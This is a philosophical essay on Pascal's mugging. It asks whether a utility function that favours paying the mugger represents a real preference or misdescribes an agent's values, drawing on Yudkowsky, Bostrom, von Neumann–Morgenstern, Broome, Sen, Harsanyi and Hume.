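# Pascal's mugging: does a utility function that pays the mugger express a real preference or misdescribe the agent's values?

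## Pascal's mugging and how a utility function is built from preferences

Pascal's mugging is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose when it is unsure what its choices will lead to. A stranger asks for a small sum and promises an enormous benefit in return, or threatens an enormous harm. The listener is almost certain that the stranger is lying. The standard rule for choosing under uncertainty is to multiply the value of each possible result by its probability, add up the products, and choose the option with the highest total. Under this rule, a large enough promise or threat gives paying the higher total. Most people who hear the story think that paying would be foolish, but they disagree about whether the fault lies in the rule, the probabilities, or the numbers that represent how much the agent cares about each result. An agent that pays is acting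 on a real preference if those numbers are sound, and on a wrong description of what it wants if they are not.

Pascal's mugging is named after Pascal's Wager, the seventeenth-century argument that eternal life with God has infinite value, so any chance that God exists justifies betting on it. Critics of the Wager can object to its use of infinite value, but that objection doesn't apply to the mugging, where every quantity is finite.

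### Five dollars and a wallet

In *Pascal's Mugging*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, Yudkowsky (2007) imagined a stranger who demands five dollars and threatens otherwise to use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to simulate and kill 3^^^^3 people. Each ^ stands for an arrow in the computer scientist Donald Knuth's notation for numbers too large to write out. One arrow is ordinary exponentiation, so 3^3 is 27. Two arrows repeat the exponentiation, so 3^^3 is 3 to the power of 27, or 7,625,597,484,987. Three arrows repeat the two-arrow operation, so 3^^^3 is a tower of exponents with more than seven trillion threes in it, and the mugger's number has a fourth arrow.

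Yudkowsky was worried about an AI that assigns probabilities by some workable version of Solomonoff induction, a formal rule that favours simple hypotheses. The rule gives each hypothesis a starting probability of 2 to the power of minus K, where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that generates it. Magic powers from outside the simulation take a long program to specify, so the mugger's story starts with a minute probability. But making the number in the story far larger barely lengthens the program. If another arrow in the number adds ten bits, the probability falls by a factor of about a thousand, while the number of lives at stake grows by a factor too large to write down. A person would laugh and conclude that the mugger is "just a philosopher out for a fast buck". An AI that ran only on the formal rule could not dismiss the story as ridiculous, and the tiny chance of 3^^^^3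 deaths would outweigh everything on Earth in its calculations.

One commenter under Yudkowsky's post objected that paying might just as well cause the deaths as prevent them, so the two possibilities cancel out. Another replied that people keep their word more often than chance would predict. Even a slight tendency to do so would be enough, because any difference between the two probabilities determines the decision once it is multiplied by 3^^^^3.

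Two years later, the philosopher Nick Bostrom turned the threat into an offer. *Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) is a three-page dialogue in which a mugger who has forgotten his gun tries to talk Blaise Pascal out of his wallet, which holds 10 livres. The mugger promises to bring back double the money the next day, then ten times the money, and Pascal refuses both offers. When asked how likely the mugger is to keep his word, Pascal says perhaps one in a thousand, so the mugger offers 2,000 times the wallet's contents. Pascal replies that he might give those odds to a repayment of 100 livres, but that 20,000 is much less likely because the mugger probably does not own that much.

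So the mugger changes currency. Pascal has committed himself to maximising expected utility, and he counts utility in happy days of life: 2,000 such days are twice as good as 1,000, with no limit to how high the total can go, no discount for days far in the future and no aversion to risk. The mugger now claims to be an Operator of the Seventh Dimension, with the power to grant any finite amount of happiness. Pascal puts the chance that he has such powers at one in a quadrillion, and the chance that he both has them and will keep his promise at one in 10 quadrillion. They agree that 10 livres are worth one happy day, which they call 1 Util. An offer of 10 quadrillion days would leave Pascal exactly even. The mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion:

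- Expected gain: 1,000 quadrillion Utils × (1 / 10 quadrillion) = 100 Utils
- Certain cost: 1 Util
- Expected surplus: 99 Utils

Pascal admits that he can find no flaw in the mathematics, and hands over the wallet.

### When a bigger promise outruns doubt

Pascal gave a good answer to the offer of 20,000 livres, and Baumann (2009), in *Counting on numbers*, noticed that the mugger never disputes it. Baumann's reply to the whole dialogue is that doubt should grow with the promise. An agent pays when the size of the promise, multiplied by the probability of delivery, exceeds the price. Suppose the price is 1 Util, and the agent gives a promise of 1,000 Utils a one-in-a-million chance. The promise is then worth a thousandth of a Util, so the agent refuses. If each tenfold increase in the promise only halves the probability, each increase makes the offer worth five times as much, and the fifth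 brings it above 3 Utils. *Notes on Pascal's Mugging*, an essay on Gwern.net, distinguishes two general cases. If the probability shrinks more slowly than the promise grows, the mugger can always find an offer large enough for the agent to accept. If it shrinks in proportion, every offer is worth the same, and if it shrinks faster, larger offers are worth less, so an agent that refused the small promise will refuse the large one too.

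Several people have tried to justify a proportional penalty. In a reply to Yudkowsky quoted in *Notes on Pascal's Mugging*, the economist Robin Hanson suggested that the harm a random person claims to be able to do has little to do with how many people actually get hurt. Very few people can be in a position to decide the fate of a vast number of others, so any one person should doubt that they are. The EA Forum's encyclopedia entry *Pascal's mugging* gives a simple version of the idea, in which the chance that someone can affect 10 people is about one in 10, the chance that they can affect a million is about one in a million, and so on.

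The penalty has drawbacks. *Notes on Pascal's Mugging* applies it to climate change, which will affect everyone born over the coming centuries, and finds that people alive today would have to start by assigning a probability of one in hundreds of billions or less to their being able to do anything about it. Yudkowsky considered a related penalty, on hypotheses that require a great deal of computation, and asked whether it would oblige him to believe that the galaxies are lights painted on a backdrop. The dialogue also contains an answer to Baumann, which the 2010 forum post *Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem* draws out. A mugger who pays in coin needs more coin to keep a bigger promise, whereas one who uses magic can rely on the same powers. Once Pascal has assigned a probability to the existence of such powers, he has little reason to think 1,000 quadrillion days much harder to conjure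 up than 10 quadrillion.

Some reasonable way of assigning probabilities may still defeat the mugger, but it would change the agent's beliefs and leave its values as they were. An agent could adopt the proportional penalty, refuse every mugger, and still be willing to stake everything it has on a machine proven to pay out an enormous prize once in 10 quadrillion spins. If that willingness is strange, the agent's beliefs about muggers cannot be the reason.

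If Pascal's credence falls more slowly than the promised reward grows, the mugger can come back for more after taking the wallet. Pascal will presumably trust him less after a day with no magic, but if his credence has dropped a thousandfold, the mugger can promise a thousand times as many days, and the expected number of happy days stays the same. The mugger can also demand more at once. If everything Pascal owns is worth 50,000 happy days to him, then at his original odds he would hand it all over for any promise above 500,000 quadrillion days. In *Notes on Pascal's Mugging*, the mugger comes back until the agent is "flat-broke", or instead asks for a lifetime of service to his cult or for help in bombing some buildings.

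### From preferences to numbers

Bostrom's Pascal arrives in the alley with his utilities already worked out. In modern decision theory the numbers come last, and preferences come first.

An outcome is a way things might turn out, described in enough detail to include everything that matters to the agent. A lottery is a set of possible outcomes with a probability for each, such as a half chance of $100, a three-tenths chance of $300 and a one-fifth chance of $200. A certain outcome also counts as a lottery, with a probability of 1. An agent prefers one lottery to another if it considers the first more desirable or more worth choosing, and is indifferent between them if it ranks them equally. A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, and the expected utility of a lottery is the sum of its outcomes' utilities, each multiplied by that outcome's probability.

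Expected utility depends on the sizes of the gaps between utilities as well as their order. *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 60 per cent. Suppose getting wet has a utility of 0, staying dry with an umbrella to carry 5, and staying dry with free hands 10. Taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5, and leaving it has 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take it. If the utilities are instead 2, 4 and 8, the outcomes keep the same order, but taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 4 and leaving it has 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, so the walker should leave it. The sizes of the gaps must therefore represent something about the walker.

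In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed how preferences between lotteries can determine the size of the gaps between utilities. They set out four conditions, or axioms, for these preferences.

Completeness requires the agent to prefer one of any two lotteries or be indifferent between them. Transitivity requires that if the agent ranks X at least as high as Y, and Y at least as high as Z, it also ranks X at least as high as Z. The usual argument for transitivity is the money pump. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) describes how someone whose preferences run in a circle will swap one thing for the next and pay a fee to get back to the first, ending up with what they began with, minus the fee. Pascal's mugging only loosely resembles a money pump, though people sometimes call it one because the victim can end up just as poor. Each time Pascal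 pays, he gets a long shot that his own utility function ranks above the money, so his preferences may be perfectly transitive.

Continuity requires that if three outcomes are ranked from worst to best, some gamble between the worst and the best is exactly as good as the middle one. People often resist this when the worst outcome is death and the best is a gain of ten dollars. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the same people would cross a street to pick up a ten-dollar bill, despite a very small chance of being killed by a car.

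Independence is the condition that mixing the same thing into two lotteries, in the same proportion, does not change the preference between them. Someone who prefers tea to coffee should also prefer a one-in-ten chance of tea to a one-in-ten chance of coffee, if they would otherwise get a glass of water in both cases. Critics have challenged independence more than the other axioms, and some theories of attitudes to risk drop it.

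Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent satisfies all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function such that the agent always ranks lotteries by their expected utility. They also proved that this function is unique apart from the choice of a zero point and a unit. Li (2025), in *From Axioms to Algorithms*, wrote out the proofs of existence and uniqueness in Lean 4, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. The theorem does not require the agent to calculate expected utilities. The mathematics is not in doubt, but it does not settle whether the utility function also measures how good the outcomes are.

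The proof includes a method for finding utilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates it with a traveller who likes Cardiff best, Bangkok next and Amsterdam least. We assign Amsterdam a utility of 0 and Cardiff a utility of 1. We then offer the traveller a choice between Bangkok for certain and a lottery over the other two cities, and adjust the chance of Cardiff until the traveller is indifferent. If that happens when the chance of Cardiff is 3/4, Bangkok has a utility of 3/4. If the traveller would give up Bangkok for even a slim chance of Cardiff, they think Bangkok is hardly better than Amsterdam, and its utility is close to 0.

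The recipe also works backwards. Anyone who assigns utilities to outcomes thereby commits the agent to particular gambles. Take four outcomes, A, B, C and D, with utilities of 0, 1, 2 and 4. The agent must then be indifferent within each row of this table:

| For certain | Gamble of equal worth | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| B | Even chance of A or C | ½ × 0 + ½ × 2 = 1 |
| C | Even chance of A or D | ½ × 0 + ½ × 4 = 2 |
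| B | Three-quarters chance of A, one-quarter chance of D | ¾ × 0 + ¼ × 4 = 1 |
| C | Two-thirds chance of B, one-third chance of D | ⅔ × 1 + ⅓ × 4 = 2 |

An agent that accepts the first two rows and the axioms has to accept the rest. In the top row, B is as good as an even chance of A or C. Replacing C with its own equivalent, an even chance of A or D, gives a three-quarters chance of A and a quarter chance of D, as in the third row.

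Now suppose the agent would not swap C for an even chance of A or D, and would be indifferent only if the chance of D were 90 per cent. The utility of D is then about 2.2, because 0.9 × 2.2 is roughly 2. Assigning D a utility of 4 misdescribes the agent's preferences, and maximising expected utility does not require the agent to take the even gamble. There may be no outcome with a utility of 4 at all, because being able to write down a larger number does not guarantee that the agent wants anything that much.

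The utilities of 4 for D and 2 for C do not mean that D is twice as good as C. If we multiply all four utilities by 10 and add 7, they become 7, 17, 27 and 47. Every row of the table still balances, so the new numbers describe the agent just as well, but 47 is not twice 27. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), its entry on rivals to expected utility, uses temperature as a comparison: Celsius and Fahrenheit have different zeros and units, and 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10. The ratios between gaps stay the same when the scale changes. The step from C to D is twice the step from B to C on both scales, 2 against 1 on the first and 20 against 10 on the second. These ratios are meaningful because they fix the odds at which the agent will gamble.

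In the alley, Pascal faces three possible outcomes: losing the wallet for nothing, keeping it, and losing it but receiving the happy days. At odds of one in 10 quadrillion, he prefers to pay only if the gap in utility between the worst outcome and the best is more than 10 quadrillion times the gap between the worst and keeping the wallet. By measuring utility in happy days, he sets that ratio at 1,000 quadrillion. The ratio implies that he would take certain gambles, but he might not actually take those gambles.

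### Bounded and unbounded utility

A utility function is bounded if the utilities it assigns to outcomes have both a finite upper limit and a finite lower limit. It is unbounded if either limit is missing. An unbounded function still gives every outcome a finite utility, but those utilities can rise or fall without limit. Bostrom's mugger exploits the lack of an upper limit, and Yudkowsky's mugger exploits the lack of a lower one.

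Suppose that Pascal's utility had a ceiling 10 billion Utils above his present state. At his odds of one in 10 quadrillion, any promise would be worth at most a millionth of a Util, and he would keep his wallet. But if he came to think there was one chance in a billion that the mugger could lift him to the ceiling, the offer would be worth about 10 Utils and he would pay. The figure of 10 billion has no meaning by itself, since a change of unit would alter it. The ceiling's effect on his choice depends on how many times larger the gap up to it is than the gap between having a wallet and losing it.

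The four axioms do not determine whether an agent's utility is bounded above. Continuity guarantees that for any prize, there is some chance of winning it so small that Pascal would be indifferent between keeping his wallet and gambling it. If his utility is unbounded above, then for any chance above zero, however small, there is some prize good enough that he would gamble. An agent can satisfy the first condition but not the second. This is always the case when there are finitely many outcomes, because one of them is the best. The question is open when there is always a better outcome, such as a longer happy life. The theorem still holds in that case if each lottery has finitely many prizes, but for lotteries with infinitely many, the expected utility may fail to converge.

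Pascal tells the mugger that his utility function is unbounded before either of them has mentioned magic. Nobody has asked him whether he would give up a day of happiness for one chance in 10 quadrillion of a life longer than the age of the universe, and then for ever smaller chances of ever longer lives. Yudkowsky considered a similar question and found that he would sooner doubt his grasp of "rationality" than give up five dollars, though he also asked whether the mistake might be his own. When the calculation favours paying and the person recoils, the person may be wrong about the gamble, or the utility function may misdescribe what the person values.

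## Two meanings of "utility function"

The phrase "utility function" has two common meanings, and a reply to the mugger that works for one can fail for the other. A representing utility function is built from an agent's preferences between lotteries, like the traveller's numbers for Amsterdam, Bangkok and Cardiff. A value measure assigns numbers to outcomes by how good they are, independently of anyone's choices between lotteries. Counts of lives saved and of happy days are both value measures. Bostrom's Pascal starts from a count of happy days and treats it as a representing utility function.

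### How one word came to mean both

In ordinary English, "utility" means usefulness. According to Broome's *Utility* (1991), Jeremy Bentham, the founder of utilitarianism, narrowed the word to mean a thing's tendency to produce benefit, pleasure or happiness. Economists later used it for the benefit itself, so that a person's utility meant how well their life was going. They also gave it a technical meaning, the value of a function that represents a person's preferences. In *Lessons from economics*, Broome asks philosophers to stop using "utility" to mean wellbeing, since "good" and "wellbeing" already mean that.

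In the technical sense, the option a person prefers has the higher utility by definition. If a smoker prefers smoking to stopping, smoking has the higher utility for him, but it does not follow that smoking is good for him. Economists have tended to assume that it does. Some think a person's good consists in getting what they prefer, and others think people prefer whatever is better for them.

Even if people always preferred the better of two certain outcomes, the utilities in expected utility theory might not measure wellbeing. They would measure it only under a further assumption, which Broome calls Bernoulli's Hypothesis after the mathematician Daniel Bernoulli. On this hypothesis, risk itself makes a prospect neither better nor worse for a person, so one unit of benefit for certain is exactly as good for her as an even chance of two units or none.

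Bernoulli had shown that money need not work this way. In his example, repeated in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it makes sense for a rich man, but not for a pauper, to pay 9,000 ducats for an even chance of 20,000, because each ducat matters less to someone who already has plenty. But Bernoulli assumed that one could simply average the benefits people get from their ducats, which Broome finds implausible. If the goodness of someone's day depended on how many hours she spent thinking about deep problems in philosophy, one hour for certain might well be better than an even chance of two hours or none.

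The assumption makes a large difference in the alley. Suppose Pascal has 10,000 happy days ahead of him, and still agrees that 2,000 days are twice as good as 1,000. But suppose his preferences between lotteries follow the square root of the number of days. The mugger's final offer of 1,000 quadrillion days then works out differently:

- Loss from paying: √10,000 − √9,999 = about 0.005
- Gain if the mugger delivers: about 1 billion
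- Expected gain: 1 billion × (1 / 10 quadrillion) = 0.0000001

Pascal keeps his wallet without changing his mind about how good any outcome is. But square roots grow without limit, so at the same odds he would pay for any promise of more than about 2.5 billion billion billion days. In Bostrom's dialogue, he gives up even this protection when he tells the mugger that he has no aversion to risk.

### What the mugger's victim prefers

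If an agent's representing utility function is correct and gives paying a higher expected utility than refusing, the agent prefers to pay. A function that ranks paying higher for someone who would rather refuse is the wrong function for that person. Someone can still attribute the wrong function to a person, as Pascal may have done to himself.

Philosophers disagree about whether a utility function measures anything beyond an agent's ranking of options, and Wedgwood's *Must rational intentions maximize utility?* describes two views. Formalists hold that an agent's preferences amount to a ranking, which the utility function redescribes. Realists hold that the strength of a preference is a psychological fact, and that the ranking is evidence for it. Wedgwood also quotes Lara Buchak's description of a more independent kind of utility, a "real mental state" that preferences merely help us discover.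 If such states exist, numbers representing them would be closer to a measure of value, since an agent could have these states without ranking gambles by the expected value of those numbers.

An accurate measure of value does not by itself determine which option to choose. Suppose saving 2,000 people is exactly 2,000 times as good as saving one, and a rescuer can either save one person for certain or take a one-in-a-thousand chance of saving 2,000. The measure ranks the three possible results and gives the distances between them, but it does not include a rule for weighing a small chance of the best result against a large chance of saving nobody. One such rule is to multiply the value of each result by its probability and add up the products. This rule favours the gamble, which saves two lives on average, over the certain rescue of one. A rescuer who refuses the gamble can still agree with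 every number in the measure, so if refusing is a mistake, it is a mistake about how to choose under risk.

### Harsanyi, Sen and Weymark

Economists have argued for decades over whether one set of numbers can both represent a person's preferences and measure her wellbeing. In the 1950s John Harsanyi gave two arguments for utilitarianism, both built on expected utility theory. In the first, as Broome explains in *Modern utilitarianism*, someone chooses which society to live in without knowing who she will be in it. She has an equal chance of being anyone there. If she is rational, she chooses the society that gives her the highest expected utility. If utility is wellbeing, that society has the highest average wellbeing and, since all the societies have the same population, the highest total.

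Harsanyi's second argument is a theorem. Broome restates it in terms of what is better for people, where Harsanyi wrote of preferences. It has three premises:

- What is better for each individual, among uncertain prospects as well as certain outcomes, satisfies the axioms of expected utility theory.
- What is better overall satisfies them too.
- If one prospect is better for somebody and at least as good for everybody, it is better overall, and if two prospects are equally good for everybody, they are equally good overall.

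It follows that we can represent overall goodness as the sum of individual utilities. Harsanyi took this sum to be total wellbeing and concluded that he had derived utilitarianism.

The economist Amartya Sen replied that the utilities in the sum might not measure wellbeing. If two people have 10 units of wellbeing between them and utility is wellbeing, a split of five each and a split of nine and one are equally good, because both add up to 10. If each person's utility is instead the square root of their wellbeing, the equal split is better, because it gives a total utility of about 4.5 while nine and one gives 4. The theorem holds either way, but only the first reading is utilitarian. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2018) recall that the theorems were first acclaimed as pathbreaking, and that Sen thought them hardly relevant to social ethics. His complaint was technical, so a committed utilitarian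 could accept it and look for a better argument. Mongin and Pivato (2018) distinguish it from the familiar ethical objections to utilitarianism.

Kenneth Arrow, another economist, had made the underlying point in 1951, in a passage that Broome quotes. If four outcomes A, B, C and D have utilities of 0, 1, 2 and 4, squaring the numbers gives 0, 1, 4 and 16. An agent that maximises the expected square root of the new numbers makes the same choices as one that maximises the expected value of the old ones. Yet the step from C to D is twice the step from B to C on the old scale, and four times on the new one. The old scale is more convenient because we can take plain averages on it, and the ratios between its steps fix the odds at which the agent will gamble. But we cannot work out from the gambles alone which scale shows how much better D is than C. Arrow thought that giving the first scale special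 ethical weight would let people's "tastes" for gambling govern how society distributes income.

In *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism* (2005), the economist John Weymark traces Sen's criticism, and his own formal version of it, to the claim that von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory is ordinal. On an ordinal scale, only the order of the numbers means anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Mohs's scale of mineral hardness, on which topaz scores 8 and talc scores 1. Topaz can scratch talc, but it is not eight times as hard. Harsanyi could not use an ordinal scale because he needs to weigh one person's gain against another's loss, which requires the differences between the numbers to mean something.

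Harsanyi's defence was that von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities express the "subjective importance" people attach to their goals, and that this is their main purpose. Broome thinks Harsanyi read this conclusion into the word "utility", because the theory defines its numbers by their role in choices under risk.

Broome then offers a better argument on Harsanyi's behalf. Suppose a guaranteed middling outcome is better for someone than an even chance of a good outcome or a bad one. The possible loss must then count for more than the possible gain. Perhaps this is all it means to say that the loss involves a greater quantity of wellbeing. If so, the utilities measure wellbeing after all, since the difference in utility is larger for the loss than for the gain.

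Broome calls the argument weak on its own, because risk to wellbeing might itself be bad, which would also explain why the gamble is worse. He thinks Harsanyi's theorem makes the argument considerably stronger. Under the theorem, the same numbers are used to weigh gains against losses within one person's prospects and between different people, which Broome thinks gives us more reason to treat them as quantities of wellbeing. Weymark accepts that Broome and the philosopher Mathias Risse noticed a feature of expected utility theory that he and Sen had ignored, but he does not find it a compelling normative argument for Harsanyi's reading.

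Greaves offers a different defence in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism* (2017). She denies that "well-being" has a precise quantitative meaning of its own that we could use to show that von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities measure it wrongly. If she is right, Pascal cannot show by counting alone that 1,000 quadrillion happy days are 1,000 quadrillion times as good as one, because how much better they are also depends on how we decide to measure well-being. If we measure it by the gambles he would take, his reluctance to hand over his wallet counts against the figure he gave the mugger.

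Sen seems to me right that the axioms do not force anyone to read utility as wellbeing, though Broome and Greaves give reasons to read it that way. The mugger's argument is incomplete on either reading. If utility and wellbeing are separate, he has to explain why Pascal should multiply wellbeing by probability. If they are the same, he has to show that Pascal's utility rises in proportion to the number of days, which he can establish only from Pascal's preferences between gambles.

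### Winning by definition

The two meanings conflict in Houshalter's *Against Expected Utility* (2015), a LessWrong post. Houshalter imagined an agent that wants to save as many lives as possible and uses the number of lives saved as its utility. Over infinitely many bets, the post argued, good and bad luck cancel out, and this agent saves more lives than it could by any other method. But nobody can make infinitely many bets, and in practice the agent would keep betting with muggers and worshipping various gods until it had nothing left. Houshalter blamed the rule of maximising expected utility and suggested looking for a replacement, perhaps one based on the median.

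The commenter VincentYu replied that a utility function is "by definition" whatever the corresponding rational agent maximises in expectation. It encodes what the agent would do in hypothetical situations and has nothing to do with repeated bets. VincentYu added that people are not consistent enough to have utility functions, that the "utility" of utilitarian discussions is usually a vaguer notion, and that Houshalter had combined the two meanings into a "chimera".

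Houshalter was not persuaded, arguing that if utility functions are defined as the functions used with expected utility, then nobody can use them with any other rule, but the definition doesn't determine which rule to use. Houshalter claimed to understand von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem and to reject its independence axiom. Houshalter thought the term "value function" would do just as well, and cared about finding a system that makes the decisions we would want, whether for ourselves or for an AI.

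VincentYu is right about the count of lives. Another commenter made the point more exactly, saying that the utility function in the theorem is not the same as one that somebody gets by declaring that every life counts equally. The theorem does not require an agent that cares about saving lives to use the number of lives as its utility. If Houshalter would refuse the mugger, then the number of lives is not the utility function that represents Houshalter's preferences, and the absurd result does not show that expected utility theory gives bad advice to someone with those preferences.

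Wedgwood makes a similar point about money. If we say that a person "prefers" whichever option has the higher expected monetary gain, these preferences will be transitive and satisfy independence, but they will have little to do with sensible choice. A person who followed them would never buy insurance for more than its expected payout. They would also pay any price for a ticket in the St Petersburg game, which pays $2 if a coin first lands heads on the first toss, $4 if on the second, $8 if on the third, and so on. Wedgwood adds that utility would be redundant, since money would already measure everything. Houshalter's agent is in the same position with respect to lives.

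Houshalter is right that a definition cannot make it sensible to pay the mugger. A definition also cannot give an agent a representing utility function. An agent has one only if its preferences satisfy the axioms, so someone who rejects independence may not have one. A person who cares about lives still has to decide what to do about a small chance of saving a great many of them. Renaming the count of lives a "value function" makes that question easier to see but does not answer it.

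Houshalter is wrong to blame the rule alone, because the agent goes broke by combining the rule with the count, and one could give up either. Houshalter did consider changing the function, but argued that bounding it would create new problems. A critic replied that the post had tried only two kinds of function. A further comment took VincentYu's definition to its conclusion, which is that agents with unbounded utility functions "just go ahead and pay the mugger". According to the comment, this may look irrational to us because such agents are too alien for us to empathise with. On this view, the mugging poses no paradox for agents that pay, and it gives us reason to doubt that we are such agents.

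### Three senses of "well specified"

Someone who defends the mugger's victim by saying that the utility function is well specified could mean that it gives every outcome a definite number, that ranking lotteries by expected utility reproduces the agent's preferences, or that it accurately represents what is good. A function can meet one of these conditions without meeting another.

A count of lives saved gives every rescue an exact number, but it misrepresents Houshalter's preferences if Houshalter would refuse to pay the mugger. A count of dollars is just as exact, but it misrepresents what is good because it values a billionaire's dollar the same as a poor person's.

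The reverse cannot happen, because numbers must exist before they can describe anything accurately. But people may have preferences, or sound views about what is good, that no set of numbers captures. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of whether an ascetic monk's life contains more or less good than a happy libertine's. There may be no answer, but assigning utilities to the two lives requires us to give one.

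A utility function can accurately represent either an agent's preferences or what is good without representing the other. A function that ranks smoking above stopping may describe a smoker's preferences accurately, even though stopping would be better for him. Broome observes that few writers now equate a person's good with whatever the person prefers, since people form preferences hastily or on bad information. Most appeal instead to what the person would prefer if rational and well informed. For the rescuer who saves one person for certain, the number of lives saved may measure exactly how good each result is, but it doesn't represent the rescuer's preferences because it ranks the gamble first.

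Bostrom's Pascal easily passes the first test, since happy days are simple to count. The mugger's argument depends on Pascal passing the second. He may pass the third, if the value of happy days grows without limit and in proportion to their number.

### Judging better and preferring

A person can believe that every life matters equally and that deaths get worse in proportion to their number, without limit, and still prefer to keep five dollars when Yudkowsky's mugger asks for it. The belief is about which outcomes are morally better, and people do not always prefer what they judge to be better. Broome notes that people in rich countries could do more good by sending most of their wealth to the world's poor than by keeping it. Someone can accept this and still not want to send the money. Sen proposed describing each person with several rankings: one for narrow self-interest, one that includes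 sympathy for others, and one for commitments that may go against self-interest. If he is right, "what a person prefers" is ambiguous until we specify the ranking.

Believing that deaths add up without limit does not make such a person inconsistent under the axioms, which constrain only preferences between lotteries. If the person's preferences satisfy the axioms, some utility function represents them, and it need not be proportional to the number of lives. An AI could be in a different position. If its designers made it choose by multiplying the number of deaths by their probability, and it did so reliably, it would have no moral belief separate from its preference. It would prefer to pay, and any mistake would be the designers', for treating the count of deaths as a description of what they themselves wanted.

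One might answer that a good person would prefer whatever is morally better, including when choosing between gambles. Broome has suggested an interpretation that allows for this, summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. On this interpretation, utilities measure how good things are objectively, and one thing is better than another if and only if a rational person would prefer it. There can then be a fact about whether paying the mugger is better than refusing, regardless of what the victim wants.

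But the equal value of lives would still not determine that fact. A person can accept that 3^^^^3 deaths are 3^^^^3 times as bad as one death, yet deny that one chance in 3^^^^3 of all those deaths is as bad as one certain death. The first claim compares outcomes, while the second compares gambles.

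## Whether preferring the long shot is a taste or a mistake

Some agents would accept the comparison between gambles too. To such an agent, one chance in 3^^^^3 of all those deaths really is as bad as one certain death, so it pays the mugger willingly. It prefers a long shot, a tiny chance of an enormous payoff bought at a certain cost, to the money in its pocket. Someone could defend it with a short argument:

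1. A utility function records what an agent prefers.
2. This agent's utility function ranks the long shot above the money.
3. A consistent preference cannot be mistaken.

So the agent that pays is acting on its true preferences.

Premise 1 is true of a utility function that represents the agent's preferences, though not of a count of lives or happy days. It also makes the rule that tells the agent to pay much weaker. If the utility of an act measures how strongly the agent desires to perform it, the rule of maximising expected utility says only that rational agents choose an act they desire at least as strongly as any other. The lecture notes *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* call this claim "seemingly innocuous". Premise 2 is doubtful for most people, since they would refuse to pay, but we can grant it for now. The first two premises establish that the agent prefers to pay. Premise 3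 is meant to rule out the reply that the agent should not prefer this, and philosophers have disputed it more than the other two.

### Carrots and peaches

A comparison of unknown origin treats preferring the long shot as a matter of taste. Someone who likes carrots more than peaches is not making an error, even if everyone else prefers peaches. Likewise, someone who prefers long shots to safe money has an unusual taste that needs no correction.

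The example of the two foods can also support the view that a utility function that favours paying the mugger misdescribes the agent's values. Suppose Anna prefers peaches to carrots, but we write down a utility function for her that ranks carrots first. That function is wrong about Anna, even though people are free to prefer carrots.

Both readings are correct, but one applies to somebody who has the unusual preference and the other to somebody who has been credited with it by mistake. The comparison does not show which of them the mugger's victim is. Two commenters under *Pascal's Mugging* disagreed about this. One argued that anybody who thinks it silly to bank on a one-in-X chance has revealed that their utilities do not differ by a factor as large as X. The other answered that the person's "judgments of silliness" might be out of line with their utility function. That answer makes sense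 only if something besides those judgments determines the function, such as the other gambles the person would take. Anna's dislike of carrots could not be out of line in this way, because nothing besides the dislike determines how much she likes them.

Tastes in food are also easier to check than a preference for long shots. A child who refuses peaches because of the fuzz may change her mind after one bite, and if she doesn't, the question is settled. Paying the mugger wouldn't test the preference in this way. At Pascal's odds, all but one of every 10 quadrillion people who paid would, on average, get nothing, as they expected. The lucky one would learn how good 1,000 quadrillion happy days are, but not whether a one-in-10-quadrillion chance of them was worth a wallet.

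Hardly anybody simply likes the mugger's gamble, as they might like carrots. Bostrom's Pascal accepts it because of a calculation. He starts from a judgement about how good happy days are, adds a rule for combining value with probability, and extends both to lives of a length he has never thought about. If the judgement or the rule is wrong, or if either stops holding as the lives get longer, his conclusion will be wrong too.

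Von Neumann and Morgenstern's construction seems to reverse this objection, because it starts from preferences between gambles and derives utilities from them. If those preferences are the starting point, then a preference for a long shot is as basic as a taste for carrots and isn't calculated from anything else.

This is a good answer for an agent whose preferences already cover every gamble, as the completeness axiom requires, but people's preferences don't. We ask someone about a few lotteries, fit utilities to the answers, and use the axioms to predict their other choices. The claim that a person prefers the long shot is usually one of these predictions. If they recoil when they actually consider the gamble, that is new evidence about what they prefer, and we may have to drop the prediction. A LessWrong commenter compared expected utility theory to logic, which derives conclusions from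 premises but doesn't make the premises true. The theory similarly derives preferences from other preferences, so someone who cannot accept the result should re-examine the preferences they started with.

### Hume on reason and preference

The best-known support for premise 3 comes from David Hume. In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), he wrote that it is "not contrary to reason" to prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratch on one's finger. His next example is closer to the mugging. He thought it no more contrary to reason to choose one's own total ruin to spare a complete stranger the slightest uneasiness.

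Hume argued that reason is concerned with truth and falsehood, and that only something that represents the world can be true or false. Passions such as anger and thirst don't represent the world as beliefs do, so they cannot be false. He allowed that we call a passion unreasonable when it rests on a belief in something that does not exist, or when we choose means that will not achieve our end. In both cases, he thought the fault lies in a judgement rather than in the passion. In his example, I want a fruit because I expect it to taste excellent, but I stop wanting it once you convince me that I am wrong.

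A victim who pays because he believes the mugger is a wizard is like Hume's man who wants a fruit because he wrongly thinks it tastes good. If he learned the truth, he would want his wallet back. Bostrom's Pascal does not make this mistake, since he thinks the mugger is almost certainly lying and pays anyway. It is harder to say whether he has chosen bad means to his end. Paying will almost certainly not bring him 1,000 quadrillion happy days, but keeping the wallet has no chance of it. Hume did not say how unlikely to succeed a means must be before choosing it is an error.

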